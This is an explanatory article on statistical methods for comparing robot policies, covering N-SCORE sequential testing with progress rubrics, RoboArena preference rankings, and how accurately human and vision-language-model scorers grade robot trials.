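The number ξ (the Greek letter xi) is between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the trial carries. X rises when the new policy scores higher and falls when the baseline does. These are four hypothetical trials with a four-stage rubric and ξ fixed at 0.5:

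| Trial | New policy | Baseline | Difference | X is multiplied by | X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | +0.75 | 1.375 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.75 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +0.50 | 1.25 | 1.61 |

The evaluator stops and declares the new policy better when X reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable rate of false findings. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 20. If these four results kept repeating, X would pass 20 on the 25th trial. If X hasn't reached the threshold by the maximum number of trials, the comparison is undecided.

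With ξ at 1, the same results would push X past 20 on the 14th trial. But if the baseline then finished a task on which the new policy scored 0, X would drop to 0 and stay there. N-SCORE therefore recalculates ξ after each trial, using the value that would make X grow fastest if future scores resembled those so far. In the published procedure, ξ starts at 0, so the first trial helps set ξ for later trials but doesn't change X.

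The threshold limits false findings because X is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets on the new policy in every trial. If the new policy is no better than the baseline, the average difference in scores is zero or negative, so the gambler can't make money on average. This holds for any ξ chosen before the trial. If more than 5% of such gamblers reached 20 and stopped there, their money alone would bring the average for all gamblers above 1, which is impossible. This result, Ville's inequality, covers the whole sequence of trials, so the evaluator can check X as often as they like.

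N-SCORE's guarantee limits how often it declares an improvement when there isn't one. The paper's formula instead describes the share of declared improvements that are false, which the proof doesn't limit. Suppose a lab tests 100 changes, of which ten help, and detects all ten. With a 5% limit, an average of up to 4.5 of the other 90 would also be declared improvements, so nearly a third of the declared improvements could be false.

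The method also needs independent trials, which is a problem when one task changes the scene for the next. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, each job starts from whatever state the previous one left. The paper therefore advises treating a whole run as one observation or allowing for the dependence between jobs.

### The Toyota trials with early stopping

To see how many trials early stopping would have saved, Snyder and colleagues applied both methods to the Toyota data. They describe six to eight equally weighted outcomes per task, fewer than some of the original hardware rubrics contain, so they may have merged some milestones. The table shows how many trials of each policy it took to confirm that the one with broader training was better, at a 5% rate of false findings:

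| Task | Progress (N-SCORE) | Success (STEP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Simulation, at most 200 trials** | | |
| Tip vegetables into large container | 38 | 154 |
| Stack containers on plate | 33 | 169 |
| Put fruit in container and cover it | 10 | 40 |
| Separate fruit and vegetables | 18 | 77 |
| Turn container upside down | Undecided | Undecided |
| **Real robot, at most 50 trials** | | |
| Install bicycle brake rotor | Undecided | Undecided |
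| Cut apple into slices | 29 | Undecided |
| Clean litter box | 36 | Undecided |
| Clear kitchen counter | 16 | 23 |
| Set breakfast table | 12 | 15 |

The five simulated tasks took 598 trials with progress scores and 1,280 with success. The real tasks took 286 with progress scores and 376 with success. Without early stopping, the simulated tasks would have taken 2,000 trials and the real tasks 500. These totals include both policies' trials and count undecided tasks at the maximum number of trials.

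In simulation, progress scores used 598 trials, 400 of them on the one undecided task. On the other four tasks, progress scores needed 198 trials and success needed 880. The reduction on the real robot was smaller, at 90 trials, and 70 of those came from the apple and litter tasks, which success alone never decided. On the two tasks that both methods decided, progress scores needed 56 trials and success needed 76.

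Most of the benefit seems to come from the progress scores rather than from N-SCORE. An older method, WSR, needed 604 simulated and 260 real trials with the same scores. But in a larger comparison of four policies from RoboArena, N-SCORE separated every pair in 1,419 trials, while WSR took 1,881 and left one pair undecided.

### A faster answer to a different question

N-SCORE tests which policy has the higher average score under the chosen rubric. In the four example trials, each policy finished the task once. If that pattern continued, both would have a 25% success rate, but N-SCORE would still identify the new policy as better after 25 trials, because its average progress is 75% and the baseline's is 44%. That result is correct for progress, but someone who only needs the robot to finish tasks would have no reason to switch.

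The apple and litter results need the same care, because the policy with broader training got further on average, but 50 trials didn't establish that it finished more often. When each policy leads at some stage, as in the clothes-folding test described earlier, one can have the higher success rate and the other the higher progress score. More trials would reduce the uncertainty in N-SCORE's ranking, but that ranking would still depend on the rubric's weights, which may not match the reader's priorities.

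Progress scores don't always reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose two policies always complete the first four of five equal stages, but one finishes the task in 90% of trials and the other in 40%. Their progress scores never differ by more than 0.2, so X can grow by at most 20% per trial. Even with the best possible ξ, N-SCORE would typically need about 33 trials of each policy using progress scores, but only about 12 using binary success.

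An evaluator who cares about both questions can test both and split the permitted error between them. Allowing 2.5% for each keeps the total risk of a false finding within 5% and raises N-SCORE's threshold from 20 to 40. The results still apply only to the particular trained policies, because repeating the same training could produce a better or worse policy. Barreiros and colleagues note that their analysis doesn't account for this randomness.

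### Why a t-test on ten trials is fragile

Barreiros and colleagues compared progress scores with Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by an estimate of its uncertainty. The test assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but rubric scores take only a few values and often pile up at 0 or 100. Barreiros and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore doesn't strictly control false findings, and they rely on about 50 or more trials to keep the problem small.

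With ten trials, the problem can be large. Suppose policy A scores 80 or 100 with equal probability, while policy B scores 100 in 90% of trials and 0 in the rest. Both have a true average of 90. Policy B has a 35% chance of scoring 100 in all ten trials. Its scores then don't vary, so its average appears to have no uncertainty, and B usually comes out significantly better in a t-test. About 29% of ten-trial comparisons between A and B therefore produce a false finding, instead of the intended 5%. With 50 trials, B's chance of a perfect record falls to 0.5%, and the rate of false findings is much lower, though still somewhat above 5%.

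This mistake can't happen with N-SCORE in ten trials. When Policy B scores 100 in a trial, it leads by at most 0.2, so X can't exceed 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. The drawback is that ten trials will often be too few for any decision. Even if the new policy scores 100 and the baseline 0 every time, N-SCORE needs six trials to reach the threshold.

### Fixing the rubric in advance

N-SCORE's guarantee also depends on choosing the rubric before seeing the results. Suppose two equally good policies differ by chance in a set of trials, with one grasping more often and the other placing more often. An evaluator who then chooses the weights can make either policy win, so the bet is no longer fair.

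The same problem arises if an evaluator tries several reasonable rubrics and reports the one with the strongest result. With five rubrics, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false finding could be as high as 25%. Snyder and colleagues (2025) warn that treating statistical significance as a target can encourage this kind of practice.

The evaluator therefore needs to write down the stages, their weights, and the rules for retries and skipped steps before the main trials begin. A few pilot trials can reveal gaps in the rubric, such as a good method that earns no points. The evaluator can change the rubric after the pilot, but should then leave those trials out of the test. Re-scoring old trials can still show how much a ranking depends on the weights, as with LingBot-VA and π0.5. But if re-scoring leads to a new rubric under which one policy wins, the evaluator needs new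 trials to confirm that win.

An evaluator comparing several policies must also decide how to divide the permitted error among the pairs. Four policies make six pairs, so splitting 5% equally leaves about 0.8% for each pair and raises N-SCORE's threshold to 120. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of trials needed by passing a decided pair's share of the error to the remaining pairs. Its method needed up to 50% fewer real trials than earlier rigorous methods. It can use simulated results to choose which pairs to prioritise, but the evaluator must fix the rules for sharing out the error before the first trial.

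## Who awards the points: human evaluators and vision-language models

In most real-robot tests, the person running the trials decides which stages of the rubric the robot reached, but some groups now use a vision-language model (VLM) to score the recorded video. Both kinds of scorer make mistakes. If they misjudge an early stage, they can credit a policy with choosing an object that the robot only happened to pass.

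### Judging whether a robot approached a cube

A person scores a trial by watching it, live or on video, and deciding which of the rubric's descriptions fit. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, tested eight AI systems on four kinds of robot and published a card for each of 20 tasks with a written description of every score. Some descriptions are much easier to apply than others:

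| Score | Opening a drawer | Taking a screwdriver out of a box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The robot engages the handle | The robot approaches the screwdriver |
| 2 | The drawer opens by 25% to 50% of its travel | The robot touches the screwdriver but fails to grasp it |
| 3 | The drawer opens by 50% to 70% | The robot grasps the screwdriver |
| 4 | The drawer opens by at least 70% for at least a second | The screwdriver is on the table to the right of the box, and the robot has let go |

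Two people with a tape measure should nearly always agree about how far the drawer opened, but they could easily disagree about whether to award the first point for the screwdriver, because the card doesn't specify how close the gripper has to come.

One of the cube-stacking results depends almost entirely on such a judgement. The table holds a red, a blue, a black and a white cube, and the first of four points is for approaching the blue one. LingBot-VLA v2 averaged 20 out of 100 over 25 trials, with a standard error of 2.0. Those figures are possible only if it earned one point in 20 trials and none in the other five. The point was almost certainly for the approach, since the others require grasping and stacking cubes. An evaluator who required contact with the cube might have given the same policy 0.

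Nor would the approach show that the policy followed the instruction, because Nguyen and colleagues had trained it only on this one task.

Evaluators also decide when to stop a trial for safety. In the same tests, a trial stopped to prevent damage scores 0, whatever the robot has already achieved. A cautious evaluator could therefore take three points away from a policy that a bolder evaluator would have allowed to continue.

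### How often people agree

Few robot papers measure whether two people would give the same trial the same score. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts graded recordings from 1 to 10 for completion, smoothness, visible collisions and efficiency, without considering which policy was used. On average, an expert's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the consensus of the others. The intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between trials, was 0.88 for a single expert's scores and 0.99 for the average of all ten.

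These numbers are high, but the experts knew whether each trial had succeeded, and in doubtful cases they considered completion first. Someone scoring a trial from scratch also has to determine whether it succeeded.

Agreement can be perfect when the categories are clear. In *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of an endoscopic robot, an outside evaluator's verdict matched the original outcome on all 546 scored videos. Agreement on timing was slightly lower, with an intraclass correlation of 0.956 for single ratings in one group of successful trials.

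The closest evidence for rubrics on ordinary manipulation tasks comes from the Toyota evaluation described earlier, where reviewers disagreed with about 6% of the rubric answers. There seems to be no published figure for how often two people agree that a robot moved towards the named object. Most of OpenVLA's half points on its language tasks depend on that judgement.

RoboColosseum offers only indirect evidence. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly divided their test sites into two halves and ranked the systems separately in each. On two of the robots, the halves ranked about 85% of system pairs in the same order. On the SO-101, a low-cost arm, the figure was only 59%, and chance would give 50%. The halves differed in their tasks, surroundings and trials as well as in their evaluators, so differences in how strictly evaluators scored may explain little of the disagreement.

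An evaluator's strictness affects a comparison of two policies less if the same person scores both on the same task, because someone who gives few points for a grasp will give few to both policies.

### How RoboArena compares policies

Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, built a large evaluation around this idea. Evaluators at seven academic institutions compared seven policies on DROID, a standard setup with a Franka arm on a movable table. They made 612 pairwise comparisons, each in several steps:

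1. The evaluator asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and supplies only their network addresses.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction, with no fixed list of tasks to follow.
3. The evaluator runs both policies, one after the other, from starting conditions that match as closely as possible.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100 for the furthest point it reached, says which one was better, and writes down the reason.

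Hiding policy names matters because evaluators can have a stake in the result. Karl Pertsch, for example, scored trials for RoboArena and was the first author of the paper that introduced π0-FAST, one of the models tested. But an evaluator may still recognise a policy by how it moves. The policy with the simplest action encoding was often inactive, and someone who had run many trials could learn to spot this.

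RoboArena has no shared rubric for unfinished tasks. A score of 0 means no progress and 100 means a finished task, and the evaluator chooses a number in between. This freedom lets evaluators test any task they can think of, but an evaluator at one laboratory might give 30 for grasping a cup while an evaluator at another gives 60 for the same behaviour.

To check the rankings against a reference, Atreya and colleagues asked the evaluator to run the other five policies on the same task after each comparison and score them too. This produced 4,284 trials (612 comparisons × 7 policies). The reference ranking orders the policies by their average progress across these trials.

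### From preferences to a ranking

The usual way to turn preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ and sets the chance that an evaluator prefers A to B at

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

If A's strength is one unit higher than B's, evaluators should prefer A about 73% of the time. Software finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded preferences.

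This model treats every comparison alike, although a task that is too easy or too hard for both policies gives little evidence of which is better. Atreya and colleagues therefore introduced a version with hidden groups of tasks, each with its own difficulty, which the model estimates from the preferences alone. A preference for A corresponds to A solving the task while B fails. Suppose A would solve a medium task 80% of the time and B 60%. The chance that only A solves it is 0.8 × 0.4 = 32%, and the chance that only B does is 0.2 × 0.6 = 12%. On a very hard task, with success rates of 4% and 2%, those chances fall to about 4% and 2%, so a single preference there should count for less.

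Atreya and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with a conventional test, in which each policy had 44 trials on 17 fixed tasks. Rankings based on preferences correlated significantly better with the reference, and the version that accounts for task difficulty did best. Averaging the progress scores from the paired trials also worked well. The researchers also calculated the mean maximum rank violation, which counts a wrongly ordered pair more heavily when the real gap between the two policies is large.

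The reference is biased toward progress scores because it is an average of progress scores. The paired trials also make up two-sevenths of its 4,284 trials, so the progress method was partly compared with its own data. Preferences still came out ahead, which is a good sign for them.

The conventional test had a different disadvantage because it used its own tasks and scenes, while the reference covers those that RoboArena's evaluators chose. Some of RoboArena's advantage may come from this overlap with the reference. The methods might also rank differently under a reference based on finished tasks, or under Snyder and colleagues' reanalysis of RoboArena's progress scores with N-SCORE.

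### Equal progress but a clear preference

In 11% of RoboArena's comparisons, or about 67 of them, the preference didn't agree with the progress scores. Either the scores were equal and the evaluator still preferred one policy, or the two pointed in opposite directions. The appendix gives examples with equal scores:

- Both policies moved a computer mouse as asked. One did it on the first try, while the other seemed to drop the mouse too early and had to pick it up again.
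- Both closed a drawer most of the way. One went straight to it, and the other was distracted by some plastic food.
- Both took an object out of a bowl and earned full marks. The evaluator preferred the one that put it on the table beside the bowl, as a more natural place.
- Both picked up a cup that they should have pushed. Afterwards, one returned to its starting position and the other kept grabbing the cup.

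Most of these differences concern how the robot worked, which a score for the furthest point reached does not measure. A rubric that deducted points for retries would have distinguished the two policies that moved the mouse, but hardly any rubric would include a preference for where to put down an object taken from a bowl.

A preference can also reflect progress that the evaluator's score does not. In another comparison, neither policy put a cloth on a screwdriver, but one left the cloth close to a banana and the other left it near neither object. The evaluator preferred the first policy. That makes sense if the banana was beside the screwdriver, but otherwise the evaluator rewarded a policy for approaching the wrong object.

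Evaluators can base their preferences on anything, so a preference is harder to interpret than a rubric score. It also doesn't show whether both policies nearly finished or both barely moved. The evaluators' written reasons help explain what happened. An automatic summary of the comments on π0-FAST's trials mentions that it put tape on the wrong plate and moved when told to do nothing. A progress score of 0 would not distinguish either mistake from a failed grasp.

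Robots tie on progress often enough for evaluators' preferences to be useful. In RoboColosseum, evaluators compared general-purpose AI models with VLAs 901 times. The general-purpose model got further in 394 comparisons, the VLA got further in 265, and 242 were tied. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both progress and preference rankings, which seems sensible because evaluators can record a preference in a few seconds.

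### Questions for a vision-language model

Kress-Gazit and colleagues (2024) considered using VLMs to answer their rubric questions, but judged that this wasn't yet reliable for real robots. *Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal* (ElMallah, Chhajer and Lee, 2025) proposed StepEval, a framework for routinely using VLMs this way.

A researcher using StepEval lists a task's steps, records the trials and sends the images to a VLM with a question about each step. For moving water between containers, the steps might be picking up the cup, lining it up with a bowl, pouring, and putting the cup down. The VLM can judge the steps all at once or one at a time, using images from one camera or several. The main result is the success rate for each step, so nobody has to choose weights for the steps.

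Researchers disagree about whether partial credit creates extra work. Snyder and colleagues think it adds essentially no work, since the evaluator watches the trial anyway. ElMallah and colleagues call labelling every step of dozens or hundreds of trials laborious and subjective. Both can be right, because typing one number, as in RoboArena, takes far less time than answering 14 questions about a task involving an apple.

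The StepEval blueprint includes two ways to check a VLM against human labels: the share of correct answers for each step and the share of trials in which every answer is correct. The second can be much lower. If a VLM answers each of three questions correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three right in 73% of trials. ElMallah and colleagues note that errors on successive steps may be linked, which would change this figure.

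*ScaleEvals* (Sandhu, Sick and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of this kind on real robots. One VLM looks at the scene and writes an instruction and a list of yes-or-no questions. After the policy has acted, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answers the questions from the video. The next task starts from wherever the objects ended up, so nobody has to reset the scene. This cut active human work from four hours to five minutes per 100 trials.

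The automatic answers agreed with human graders on 90.7% of 1,454 questions from 525 trials. The 9.3% disagreement rate is somewhat higher than the 6% between people in the Toyota evaluation, although the tasks and questions were different.

This check covers the answers but not the choice of questions. For putting a marker in a cup, the example questions are whether the robot grasped the marker, whether it picked the marker up, and whether the marker ended up in the cup. No person decided how much lifting should be worth, yet a robot that lifts the marker and drops it on the table scores 67.

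Even so, the system ranked five policies much as people did. Its estimates of policy strength correlated at 0.94 with average progress in separate human-scored tests, which had up to 40 trials per policy. The rankings differed only in the bottom two places, where the system put MolmoAct2 just ahead of GR00T N1.6. In the human-scored tests, GR00T N1.6 led by 34.3 to 27.0.

### FLORA's rubrics

NVIDIA's FLORA, released in October 2026, includes a model trained to grade whatever rubric the user supplies. Leng, Man and colleagues (2026), in *FLORA*, give each step between two and five permitted scores, and the highest scores for all the steps add up to 1. Their example is cutting an apple:

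| Step | No credit | Partial credit | Full credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp the apple | 0: no grasp | 0.2: touched it but did not grab it | 0.4: firm grasp |
| Pick up the knife | 0: not picked up | 0.15: grasped it but dropped it | 0.3: secure grip |
| Cut the apple in half | 0: no cut | 0.15: partial cut | 0.3: cut all the way through |

The vision-language model receives the instruction, the rubric and a separate video from each camera, typically one above the robot and one on each wrist. It reasons in text and then picks one of the permitted scores for each step. It therefore can't give 0.27 for a grasp that looks fairly firm, but it still has to distinguish touching an object from grasping it, a difference worth 20 points out of 100 in this rubric.

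To measure how accurately models score, Leng and colleagues built RubricBench from 40 recordings, covering ten tasks, that people had graded with rubrics. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the human's scores on each rubric item, so mistakes in opposite directions can't cancel. Suppose that, out of 100 points, a person gives the apple robot 40 for the grasp and 15 for the knife, and a model gives it 20 and 30. The totals, 55 and 50, differ by only five points, but the error is 20 + 15 = 35.

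The table compares FLORA with some general-purpose models. It also includes RoboRewardBench, a public set of 2,831 recordings that people rated from 1 (complete failure) to 5 (complete success). Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Model | RubricBench error, out of 100 | RoboRewardBench average error, on the 1-to-5 scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 | 0.55 |
| FLORA | 6.5 | 0.40 |
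| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.4 | 0.78 |
| Kimi K3 | 15.6 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.1 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.6 | 0.83 |

The choice of scorer matters because an average error of 33 points could hide most differences between policies, while an error of 4 or 7 points is small enough for many comparisons. But in all the RubricBench recordings, people steered the robots by remote control. A VLA may fail in stranger ways, such as hovering over an object or moving directly to the wrong one, and those trials could be harder to score. It is also hard to say how close an error of 3.6 points is to human performance without knowing how much two people's scores would differ on the same recordings.

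FLORA's lead on RoboRewardBench comes from partly finished tasks. GPT-6 Astra was at least as accurate on complete failures and complete successes. In one recording, the robot was supposed to knock a bottle off the table but only knocked it over. People and FLORA both rated this 3 out of 5, but GPT-6 Astra gave it 1. A scorer that works well for measuring success rates may therefore be less suitable for awarding partial credit.

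### Small physical differences

The automatic scorer in ScaleEvals wrongly gave credit more often than it wrongly withheld it. Its errors tended to occur when depth was hard to judge, when something blocked the view, or when it was unclear whether the gripper was touching an object. These details distinguish approaching an object from touching or grasping it. The system also samples three images a second and sends every other one to the model, so it could miss a brief touch.

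Other scorers have trouble with near misses too. *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared two recordings of a robot told to press the enter key. In one, the gripper came close to the key but never pressed it. Of three models trained to score robot videos, RoboReward and SOLE-R1 rated this failure as a success, and Robometer gave both recordings nearly the same score.

Scorers can also describe a mistake correctly and still give it the wrong label. Leng and colleagues had models label each moment of 40 recordings as normal, suboptimal or a failure. When part of an assembly fell onto the table, GPT-6 Astra's description included the fall, but its label was only suboptimal. GPT-6 Astra detected none of the 300 moments that people had labelled as failures. FLORA detected about 160 of them (53%), but it also labelled more than 400 of the 3,942 normal moments (about 11%) as failures.

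How much such errors affect a comparison depends on whether they are the same for every policy. Suppose a policy truly reaches a stage in a share r of its trials. The scorer misses a share m of those successes and wrongly credits a share f of the failures. The measured rate is then

measured rate = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f

If m and f are the same for two policies, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by 1 − m − f, so it shrinks but the same policy stays ahead. With m at 3% and f at 15%, a true gap of 30 percentage points is measured as about 25.

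The scorer's errors can change the ranking of policies that fail in different ways. Suppose policy A grasps the carrot in 40% of trials and otherwise stops just above it, which the scorer mistakes for a grasp 30% of the time. Policy B grasps it in 45% of trials and otherwise stays well away, which the scorer mistakes for a grasp only 5% of the time. If the scorer misses no real grasps, A's measured success rate is 58% and B's is about 48%. Checking the scorer on a random sample of trials from each policy would reveal this problem, which a single accuracy figure for all the policies could hide.

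The way ScaleEvals combines scores makes false credit more serious. It matches similar trials of two policies and converts their progress scores, P_A and P_B, into A's share of a win:

A's share = (P_A + 0.01) ÷ (P_A + P_B + 0.02)

Policy A gets two-thirds of a win if it scores 100 against 50, but more than 99.9% of a win if it scores 33 against 0. A tie therefore becomes an almost complete win if both policies achieved nothing and the scorer wrongly credits A with a single grasp.

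### When the instruction changes but the video doesn't

A scorer should give a video much less credit if someone pairs it with an instruction for a different task. Memmel and colleagues tested this by showing GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt. They told the model that the robot was unfolding the shirt and asked for a score at each moment. The model wrote a short program that measured how much the picture changed from one frame to the next, so the robot earned points for moving.

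Memmel and colleagues then paired many videos with many instructions, including instructions for other tasks. Models trained on robot recordings generally separated the correct pairs from the wrong ones. Methods that use a general VLM without such training could not, and tended to give every pair some progress. The exception was their own method, Describe & Assess, which consistently gave the wrong pairs no progress.

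A real-robot test showed the same weakness when the robot chose the wrong object. The instruction was to put the fruit in the bowl, but π0 kept picking up an ice cream cone instead of the banana. TOPReward, which uses a VLM's confidence that the video matches the instruction, gave high scores to trials with either object. Describe & Assess gave the ice cream trials 0. Training on the scores from Describe & Assess raised the policy's success rate from 10% to 100%, while the rate was 5% after training on TOPReward's scores.

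Describe & Assess hides the instruction during part of the scoring, which keeps the VLM from describing what the robot was supposed to do as though it had done it. The VLM first lists the objects involved, whether or not they matter for the task. In a separate request, it then describes what the robot did, with the list but without the instruction. Finally, it receives the instruction, writes down what success would look like and scores the description against that. RoboArena similarly hides the policies' names so that evaluators can't favour one.

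In a test of the method's parts on a set of ranked recordings, agreement with the human ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.49 when the VLM scored the video directly. Agreement rose to 0.56 when the VLM first wrote out the conditions for success, so written criteria seem to help models as well as people. Also hiding the instruction, but without providing the list of objects, lowered agreement to 0.46 because the descriptions left out things that mattered. With all three parts, agreement was 0.63. The method depends on what a model can put into words, and Memmel and colleagues expect it to have difficulty with exact distances and positions.

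RubricBench and the accuracy check in ScaleEvals compare answers about the task the robot was given, so they don't show how those scorers would respond to a swapped instruction. A laboratory can test this with its own recordings. If the robot lifted a carrot while a banana was also on the table, the laboratory can change "carrot" to "banana" in both the instruction and the rubric and have the video scored again. The scorer should then award no points for reaching, grasping or lifting.
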